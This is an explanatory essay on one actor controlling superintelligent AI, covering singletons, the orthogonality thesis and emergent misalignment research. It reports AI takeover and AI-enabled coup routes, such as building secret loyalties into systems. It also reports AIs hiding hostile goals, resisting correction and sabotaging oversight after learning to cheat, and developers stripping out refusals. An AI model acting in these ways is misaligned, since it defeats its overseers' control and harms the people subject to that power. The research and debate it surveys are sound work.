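# What one actor in control of superintelligent AI could make of the long-run future

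## What single-actor control means and which questions it raises

Single-actor control of superintelligent AI is a hypothetical situation in which one person, group, state or AI system has the final say over the most capable AI in existence, and no rival can resist or remove it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, including strategy and invention. Nobody has built such a system, but philosophers and AI governance researchers study the case because such control might let one actor's preferences determine what happens to everyone alive now and everyone who comes later. Some conclude that the actor could steer the long-run future to any end, however arbitrary or unappealing, such as filling a galaxy with monuments to one man. That conclusion combines claims about what AI can do, what rulers want and what is worth having, and a person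 can accept some of them and reject others.

### The singleton

A world under unified control is usually called a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power is harder to achieve. A government that taxes the whole planet but could still fall to a coup is not a singleton, and neither is a secure world government on Earth if independent space colonies or alien civilisations are within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

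Under this definition, the agency could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as one agency in his broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code could also qualify. If followers of the code must favour one another, then once enough people keep it and can identify those who don't, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. A singleton could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

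Single-actor control is a narrower idea than a singleton. It covers only singletons that have a *controller*, meaning a person, group, state or AI system whose decisions are final. A dictator can decide alone to start building monuments, but nobody can do that in a world that has converged on shared values. A world republic and a world tyranny both have the two powers of a singleton, so we can predict very little about a world's future just from knowing that it has one.

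Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because a singleton could solve global coordination problems. He also points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational bodies. This trend is weak evidence, since a move towards larger units could just as well stop at three or four of them. Bostrom also notes that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while wide use of cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control.

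### Who the controller could be

The simplest case of single-actor control is one person with an obedient AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers to hold the capital, officials to collect taxes, and elites who prefer them to a rival. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, observe that automated security and surveillance could let a regime sustain itself without support from wider elites or the public. If machines also do the research, farming and fighting, the ruler no longer needs people who might refuse orders to carry them out.

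The AI itself might limit its controller's power, depending on how it is aligned. An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its controller wants, whatever that is. It has *value alignment* if it pursues good ends of its own and may refuse a controller's bad ones. If ordered to starve a rebellious province, an intent-aligned system would plan how to do it, while a value-aligned system would refuse. Bostrom and his co-authors include among their policy aims techniques for making sure that superintelligent AI "behaves as intended", which leaves open whose intentions count. If engineers achieved only intent alignment, the AI would serve whoever ended up controlling it. (Whether a superintelligence could serve any goal at all depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.) Value alignment complicates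 the definition of a controller, because a person whose AI can refuse orders does not have the final word on the matters where it would refuse, and to that extent the AI shares in the control.

A small group differs from one person because its members can disagree, bargain and expel each other. It may have no settled goals beyond what its decision procedure produces on a given day. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes how such a group could end up in charge without setting out to rule. Whoever builds the superintelligence has to align it with either a chain of command or a written constitution. The obvious default is to give the project's governing board ultimate authority, including the power to interpret unclear passages in the constitution and to amend it. If superintelligent labour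 then becomes more than 99 per cent of the economy, the board decides what happens next for the world, including whether to hand power back to elected governments. The argument is weakest where it assumes that governments would stand by while the board's power grew. According to the essay, the outcome depends on a rapid and sustained intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster than outsiders can respond.

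States have courts, elections, rules of succession and many people with a say. These could survive the arrival of superintelligence, and a state that kept them would be a very different controller from a junta. But Forethought warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or the army. On that view, control by a state may lead to control by a few people inside it.

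The remaining kind of controller is an AI that answers to no one. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates this from the case in which some humans use AI to seize power over the rest. He distinguishes *domination*, in which someone holds illegitimate power over others, *incapacitation*, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Under a human tyrant with an obedient AI, billions of people could suffer the first two, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a dictator's whims are still a human influence on events. If an AI were in charge, humanity would lose even that influence. Bales adds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he regards the case for expecting such empowerment as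 speculative.

An AI could gain final authority by force, but people could also give it that authority. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi describes a debate in late 2026 over "handoverism", the idea of entrusting the future to an aligned superintelligence. He opposes it but expects very strong pressure towards it, because the known alternatives look worse in one way or another once such a system exists.

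### Reachable, likely and desirable

People discussing single-actor control often conflate what the controller *could* do, what it *would* do and what it would be *good* for it to do. A little notation distinguishes the three.

Let $f$ stand for a long-run future, described coarsely ("one family rules the solar system", "a world assembly decides"). Let $P(f \mid a)$ be the probability of $f$ if the controller takes course of action $a$. A future is *reachable* if some course of action open to the controller would bring it about with high probability:

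$$R = \{\, f : P(f \mid a) \geq 0.95 \text{ for some available } a \,\}$$

Any high threshold would work in place of 0.95. How specifically the outcome is described matters more. For example, a controller who hands power to a world assembly can reliably ensure that the assembly decides, without being able to guarantee any particular decision.

Which futures are *likely* depends on who the controller is and what it wants. Write $c$ for those facts and $q(a \mid c)$ for the probability that such a controller picks course $a$. Then

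$$p(f) = \sum_a q(a \mid c)\, P(f \mid a)$$

This leaves some probability for accidents, which are futures that no plan would reliably produce but that a bungled plan might. The example below ignores accidents and spreads all the probability over $R$. If nobody knows yet who will gain control, $p$ is an average over the candidates, weighted by each one's chance of gaining it.

To measure how *desirable* the overall prospect is, we assign each future $f$ a value $V(f)$ and take the expected value, $\sum_f p(f)V(f)$. The controller's own ranking of futures belongs in $c$, because it affects what the controller does, but it has no special weight in $V$. A future in which a tyrant gets exactly what he wants may still have a value of zero.

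In a hypothetical case, a general controls a superintelligence and can bring about any of a hundred futures, $f_1$ to $f_{100}$. His ambitions are narrow, so he will probably build an empire of monuments ($f_1$, probability 0.55), leave society much as it is under his family's rule ($f_2$, 0.30), or devote the world to his religion ($f_3$, 0.12). The other 97 futures share the remaining 0.03 equally. Exactly one of the hundred futures is good, with a value of 1, and the rest have a value of 0.

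If the good future is $f_{57}$, the general has full power to bring it about, but the chance that he chooses it is 0.03 divided by 97, or about 0.0003, which is also the expected value of his rule. If the good future were $f_2$ instead, the expected value would be 0.30, nearly a thousand times as much, although he would be no more powerful and could bring about just as many good futures. Better technology would not help much. If it added nine hundred futures to the set and they shared the same 0.03 with the other 97, the three he cares about would keep their probabilities.

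The example also shows which disputes matter in which circumstances. Suppose someone proved that no AI would help bring about $f_{57}$. If $f_{57}$ is the good future, the proof lowers expected value by 0.0003. A proof that the AI would refuse to help build monuments could change expected value far more, because the 0.55 probability assigned to monuments would have to shift to other futures.

The slide happens easily with real arguments. Bostrom and colleagues write that if the first superintelligent AI, or the entity controlling it, gains a decisive strategic advantage, the future could end up "wholly determined by this first-mover". This is a claim about $R$, and they qualify it. They say that the outcome depends on what the AI or its principal does with the advantage, and they claim only that such concentration is likelier than in more familiar circumstances, not that it is likely. A reader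 who concludes that an arbitrary or terrible future is probable has assumed a value for $p$ that the argument does not give.

The outer limit on $R$ is *technological maturity*, the state in which practically every technology that can be discovered has been discovered. Bostrom and his co-authors define it by its effects, as capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. They expect superintelligence to speed progress toward it. The technologies they anticipate include self-replicating spacecraft, which on the estimates they cite could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars if no other civilisation is in the way. A controller at that stage would have far more futures open to it than any government has had. Some of those futures might still be excluded from $R$ because the AI would not pursue them, or because the result would not last. Whether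 a result lasts depends on lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have a non-trivial probability than before.

Unlike $R$ and $p$, $V$ depends on a moral standard. An egalitarian and a hedonist can agree on every fact about what the general can do and will do, and still assign different numbers to $V$. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* avoids picking one standard by asking which policies look better under many moral standards at once. That works for choosing a direction of policy, but not for determining how good a particular future is.

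### Routes to control, and who leads today

Writers describe several ways one actor might gain such control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power even in an established democracy. They could replace human soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, weapons development and cyber offence. The newsletter version names heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. A country might also outgrow the rest. Forethought suggests it could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, without fighting anyone, by claiming unowned resources in the solar system, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls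 on the Earth. Or states might merge their efforts into one international project, which would then hold the only superintelligence and could grow into something like a world government.

No one has such control now. Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The leading model then changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of these changes were from one OpenAI model to another, and any rise in score counted, however small. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against Astra's 169 (Bogaart,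 Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reports a separate ranking, also had Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, ahead of a new OpenAI model and one from Google. A lead on a benchmark index gives a company neither of the powers in Bostrom's definition, and short leads among today's models are weak evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion, when a few weeks might matter much more. $R$, $p$ and $V$ describe what could follow once an actor has control, however likely or unlikely it is that an actor gets it.

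## Whether a superintelligence would serve any goal it was given

The earlier example makes the large assumption that the general's AI would carry out whichever of the hundred futures he chose. A superintelligence might be unable to care about monuments, or might conclude that they are a poor use of a galaxy's resources and stop building them. Even if a superintelligence could care about monuments, engineers might not know how to make one that does. An AI that does try to serve the general might still refuse some orders and interpret others in ways he never intended.

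### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard argument that intelligence sets almost no limit on goals. He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means. The *orthogonality thesis* is that possible agents lie almost everywhere on this graph, so a superintelligence could devote itself to ending disease or to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. One can set out the argument in four premises:

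1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill works about as well for one end as for another.
3. An artificial mind need not share the ends that evolution gave to humans.
4. Getting better at finding means does not by itself replace the ends an agent already has.

Bostrom supports the point about evolution by arguing that human minds differ little compared with the full range of possible minds. On that scale, the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are very similar, though the two seem like opposites to us. An alien would also be a product of evolution, so it would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi for ever, than one with humanlike values.

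Most of the dispute is over whether becoming more skilled would change an agent's goals. David Hume held that a belief, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, cannot move anybody to act unless a desire goes with it. If he was right, no discovery could by itself make an agent that wants only to count grains of sand start wanting to help people. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, though. Even if beliefs can sometimes motivate action on their own, an agent could have desires strong enough to override them. A very intelligent agent might also never form the motivating beliefs, or it might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

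The word "almost" covers some exceptions. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and it's hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. He also sets aside goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time it is unsure what to do.

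An agent can pursue an impossible goal, as mathematicians have done, but a goal that contradicts itself is harder to act on. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of an AI instructed both to make paperclips under 20 nanometres long and not to make them. The AI needs some tiebreaker before it can do anything about small paperclips.

These exceptions rule out little that most controllers would want. A tyrant's wish for monuments, or for his family to rule forever, is consistent and doesn't require the AI to be stupid. But it may be impossible to write down what he wants. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, observes that human values seem too complex to program explicitly. A programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses, and philosophers can't agree on how to define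 it even in English.

### Possible, buildable and trainable goals

People who cite the thesis often move from the claim that a mind could exist to the claim that someone could make it. It helps to separate three properties that a goal $G$ might have:

- $G$ is *possible* if a highly intelligent agent with goal $G$ could exist in our universe.
- $G$ is *buildable* if people who can build a superintelligence at all could build one with goal $G$.
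- $G$ is *trainable* if developers who aim for $G$ with today's methods would very probably get it, say $P(\text{AI has } G \mid \text{developers train for } G) \geq 0.95$.

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal. A controller who wants a particular future also needs a way to give it a chosen goal. Bostrom notes that this might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build the superintelligence. Today's methods for giving AI systems goals matter most for the first superintelligence, since an actor who already has an obedient one could ask it to help build the next.

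Armstrong's argument that such an agent is possible starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, so there is an AIXI for every such goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent whose task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the designer's goal. The resulting design would show that such an agent is possible, even though its designer could not exist.

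He then lists what someone who denies the thesis must believe. There must be some goal $G$ that no efficient algorithm could pursue, even if a human society spent a million years trying to design one, with vast resources and a very strong motive. His example of such a motive is a powerful being that promises great rewards for success and destruction for failure. No pattern of rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce such an algorithm either. Since a society is a kind of intelligent agent, it must also be true that no rich and determined human society could pursue $G$ effectively. This last claim is false if $G$ is building monuments, because ancient Egypt built pyramids.

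*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* criticizes the use of AIXI. The preprint points out that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that interprets everything AIXI does. With a bad choice, AIXI performs arbitrarily badly, so its intelligence depends on a form of embodiment. This is a fair complaint against treating AIXI as an absolute standard. It is a much weaker objection to the argument from the million-year society, which doesn't rely on AIXI. To refute the orthogonality thesis, one would also have to show that some goals have no suitable embodiment.

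Armstrong also argues that people who could build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals. Some designs have a slot for a goal, called a utility function, which the builder can fill with anything. Neural networks have no such slot, but an AI modelled closely on humans could have any goal that a human has ever had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. To extend the range further, Armstrong imagines someone with a gun to his head, who will file papers, walk dogs or bomb villages without becoming any less clever. A designer could build the gunman and the victim into one system, with a simple part that measures progress towards the goal $G$ and punishes the intelligent part whenever progress falls behind.

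For AI beyond the human level, he describes two ways the thesis could fail. Under *incompleteness*, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence humans could design would be able to have. Under *convergence*, every such superintelligence ends up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to occur even if the builders foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. Immoral builders would design their AI not to care about morality, and a self-improving AI with goal $G$ would try to keep $G$ through each improvement, because its successor would otherwise do less to achieve $G$.

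His best argument is about oracles, superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal $G$ could ask an oracle what would follow from each of its options and pick the one that best advances $G$. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with goal $G$. If no superintelligence can have $G$, then nobody can build an oracle and connect it to such an AI, which is odd, because any superintelligence has to be able to predict consequences. A human tyrant could also use the oracle in place of the human-level AI. He would be slower, but he would only need an AI that answered his questions honestly, not one that shared his aims.

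Armstrong admits that these arguments are weaker against incompleteness than against convergence, and says they make the thesis more likely for buildable agents but don't prove it. He thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mostly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so designers have to work to put them in.

Whether today's methods could give a superintelligence any chosen goal is an empirical question. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds some support in reinforcement learning, where developers specify a reward and can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward function. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because a flaw in the scoring rewarded it. This is evidence that a system's skill doesn't determine its goal, but also that developers can aim at one goal and get another, which would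 be a problem for a controller who wants a specific outcome. Dung leaves open whether the broad abilities of a superintelligence could come from just any reward function, and whether the argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

The resources required may also limit which goals a superintelligence could be given. *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that a fully general system, whose goals could be swapped freely, would take far too many resources to build. Real systems trade generality for efficiency at recurring tasks, so full orthogonality lies at one end of a range of designs. If this is right, a controller needs few resources to get an AI that pursues goals close to its training, and more to get one that pursues eccentric goals. An actor with most of the world's computing power might be willing to use the extra resources.

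### Whether it would discover that its goal was bad

Suppose someone builds the general's AI and it works well for a year. It reads all of moral philosophy and concludes that nobody should spend a galaxy on monuments. Would it stop working toward them?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think defenders of the orthogonality thesis rely on too narrow an idea of intelligence. They accept that any level of purely instrumental intelligence can go with any goal. But people who warn about superintelligence usually imagine a greater degree of human-like intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and an AI that greatly exceeds us in nearly every domain should also be able to question its own goal.

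Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, the program can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent, but it never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find no principled reason why a program that can think about things outside the game would never think this.

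Dung answers that a superintelligence could reason about morality and still not care about it. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a superintelligence that gives the best answers in the world to moral questions and writes excellent ethics papers. An AI whose only final goal is making paperclips can consider whether to adopt a better goal, but adopting one would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it has no motive to switch. Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply and said that it needs its own argument, since many philosophers think that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it.

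Another difficulty is that humans do revise their deepest aims. Dung suggests that an AI's goals may be better compared to basic human drives like breathing and eating, which people don't revise. That comparison is shaky, since people on hunger strike at least override the drive to eat. More plausibly, he also suggests that in current AI, training seems to fix a system's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

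A stricter version of the objection uses metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Dung attributes the argument to Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it (moral internalism). On these assumptions, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and so have some motivation to follow them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent towards internalism. So at most 41 per cent could hold both views, and probably fewer do, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

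Dung grants all three assumptions and still rejects the conclusion, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what an intelligent machine will do. A professor of ethics might give sound moral advice and feel no pull to follow any of it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist. They say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to act, perhaps because she uses the words without their full meaning. They would say the same about an AI that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, but the AI would be no less dangerous. Bostrom replies similarly to philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves. He argues that an agent might lack whatever faculty lets a fully rational being grasp moral facts and still be superb at planning.

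*Against Coercion* (2026) presents a realist view on which a future AI will follow objective values, whatever its designers want, if moral realism is true and the AI is a genuine moral agent. A bad ruler could then bring about fewer futures, because his own AI would refuse to build some of them. But the argument depends largely on the AI being a genuine moral agent, and a tyrant would not have to build one. The paper also notes that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them.

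A further objection is that intelligence always comes with values. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to flourish. The paper concludes that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic. The argument seems right about animals, but it is less clear why it should hold for a system that never had to keep itself alive. An AI that learns from human writing might still pick up human values along with human knowledge.

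Petersen gives the most detailed argument for a moral superintelligence, starting from a difficulty that Bostrom accepts. Nobody can write a complex final goal into a program in advance, so the AI has to learn it. But to learn a goal, the AI needs some standard for getting it right. If it corrects a goal of making paperclips by appeal to a deeper goal, the deeper one was its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its beliefs, its plans and the possible readings of its goal until they fit together, and it can revise any of them.

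He then argues that coherence has to extend over time. His example is Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street based on an earlier case of Derek Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for next Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent can't work against itself like this and has to cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and split itself, so an AI has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. It also has no sharp line between its past selves and its designers, so it should take their purposes into account when it works out its own. There is no sharp line between its designers and everybody else either, so the AI ends up looking for the most coherent combination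 of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning.

Every step in this argument has to hold, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If someone specified a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the AI might have nothing left to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". The step from the designers to everybody else looks weakest. An AI could agree that no sharp line separates persons and still give most weight to those closest to it, as people do with their families. If that step fails, the AI will carefully work out what its makers wanted and do it, even if they are tyrants.

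This doesn't settle whether a human ruler would come to see moral truth, since judgement and motive may be connected differently in humans than in machines.

### Why early conduct says little about the end

Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that only wants to compute pi doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it has a reason to survive because it can't compute pi if someone destroys it.

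The argument also applies to human controllers. A ruler who wants a free world assembly and one who wants a dynasty both need to survive, prevent a rival AI, protect their data centres and secure energy. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent agent without rivals would have reason to develop self-replicating spacecraft and gather resources from far beyond the solar system, even if it cared only about its home planet. It could use the surplus to build computers that plan better for the planet and stronger defences around it. Once a single probe can copy itself, expansion takes very little further effort. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might use up resources without limit, checking again and again that it had made 32.

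A rough calculation shows how little an observer would learn. Suppose that people think it equally likely that a new controller plans an assembly ($A$) or a dynasty ($D$), and let $E$ be the early conduct they see, such as seizing chip factories and building defences. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid D)}$$

If a future liberator would act this way with probability 0.90 and a future dynast with probability 0.95, the odds become about 0.95 to 1, and the probability of an assembly falls from 50 to about 49 per cent. A ruler reveals far more about his intentions by giving up something that only a dynast would want to keep, such as the power to name a successor. A dynast could do this to pass as a liberator, but he would lose something he wants.

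Bostrom also warns that an AI system that cooperates for instrumental reasons behaves well only as long as doing so serves its goal, and that its conduct may change at once when its situation changes. The similarity has limits, because an actor in sole control might decline to develop a technology that would make rebellion easier, violate its values, or not be worth the resources it requires.

How strong the tendency is is open to dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes it as a default tendency of agents with most possible final goals, at least if they are instrumentally rational. From this the paper suggests only that, before deploying a new agent, we shouldn't be extremely confident that it won't seek power. Developers and rulers also don't pick goals at random from among all possible ones, so we can't infer from the general tendency how often a real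 controller would send out probes.

### What narrow training does to the rest of a model

Anyone who wants an AI with an unusual goal will probably have to train it, so it matters whether training can change one aim without changing the others. The best evidence comes from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

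Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

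Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, for giving wrong answers in narrow fields. The model became misaligned in other fields too, and in its reasoning it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

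They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was one they call the toxic persona feature. Amplifying it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment.

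Later work has traced this structure further back. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four openly available models. Steering a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that one can extract the persona structure before any narrow training. So the bad examples seem to push the model towards a kind of character it had already learned from human writing.

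The effect is large in other models as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20 and 25 per cent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model, gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time before training on wrong advice and misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time afterwards.

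These percentages depend on how the researchers score answers, usually with another model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which GPT-4o rates a thousand answers to each of 56 questions, discards those that score below 50 out of 100 for coherence, and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. Wang and colleagues used different prompts and a stricter standard, under which a model that merely says it wants more power does not count as misaligned, though people worried about how a ruler's AI would behave might want to count it.

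Misalignment also spreads unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal state before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. In one test with real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat showed no broad misalignment, although they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Only 200 harmless examples were enough to completely undo the misalignment from insecure code.

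If anything, this finding supports the orthogonality thesis that strange combinations of goals and abilities are possible, since a few thousand examples turned a helpful model into a malicious one that could still answer coherently. But it raises a problem for trainability. A controller might train an AI to deceive foreign rivals while wanting it to be candid with him. These experiments suggest that he might get a generally deceitful AI that deceives him too. They involve today's language models and mostly measure answers to questions, so they can't establish whether a superintelligence's goals would be linked in this way. Better methods might separate them, and how easily the effect was reversed suggests that developers who notice the problem can do something about it.

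### Refusals, laws and vague orders

Developers also try to build in limits of their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The reasoning is that soldiers and officials could refuse a ruler's orders, so an AI that can replace them should be able to refuse too. A model that followed this rule would serve many goals but refuse those that would make its user a dictator.

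In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a broader proposal, that AI agents be designed to obey the law even when their principals order them to break it. This would restrain a president who orders an illegal arrest, but it would do less against one who already controls the legislature and the courts, because he can change the law before giving the order.

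Both proposals depend on who controls the training. Wang and colleagues describe a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made for research by filtering refusals out of its training data and rewarding it for answering every request. It scored 7 per cent on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not generally malicious. So a developer can remove refusals without making a model malicious in general, and an ambitious head of an AI company would want a model close to this. Built-in refusals therefore restrain customers, and perhaps junior staff, much better than they restrain someone who can order a new training run. They might still restrain that person if the model refuses to help with its own retraining, or if enough engineers refuse.

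An AI that refuses nothing still has to decide what its orders mean, and its interpretation can determine whether the result is catastrophic. Petersen shows that an order to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips that are too small to clip any paper, so flimsy that they would snap, or present only in a simulated world. An AI that counts only useful paperclips has a reason to keep paper around, and perhaps people who use it, while one that counts anything of the right shape does not.

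Real rulers' orders would be vaguer. Suppose the general tells his AI to make his nation great for ever. It could follow his literal words, what he had in mind when he spoke, or what he would say if he understood the options. It must also decide who belongs to the nation a million years from now and whether digital copies of its citizens count. It could ask him, but he is awake for perhaps sixteen hours a day, and the AI might face millions of such choices in that time. He would settle a few, and the AI would settle the rest according to its own habits of interpretation. A perfectly obedient AI could therefore have more influence on the details of the future than the person it obeys.

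The crudest misreadings may be unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would understand human instructions so poorly that it takes them literally. Today's language models already show a good grasp of morality and are less prone to exploit a badly worded request. But Dung's distinction applies here too, since an AI can understand exactly what the general meant without caring about it. And where he meant nothing in particular, as with the digital copies, even an AI that cared would have no intention of his to work out.

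### Whether anyone could control it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would absorb its owners' power instead of adding to it. Broadly, he reasons that people could not follow or check a system so much faster and more complex than they are, that a system with goals of its own would have instrumental reasons to resist correction, and that competition would push owners to hand over more and more decisions. Eventually an owner would approve plans on the AI's recommendation without understanding them.

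Checking an AI's goals is difficult, as critics of the wider argument about power-seeking acknowledge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* grants that even current systems are hard to interpret, and that an AI with hostile goals would have a reason to hide them.

One reply is that a gap in ability doesn't by itself create a conflict. If almost any final goal is possible, an AI could have the goal of obeying a particular general and keeping him well informed, and it would use its speed to help him understand. This is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible in principle, but somebody still has to give the AI that goal and make sure the AI keeps it. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that the case for orthogonality supposes that a superintelligence *could be* programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. Nobody has yet shown how to do this, and the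 experiments on narrow training suggest that present methods are rather imprecise.

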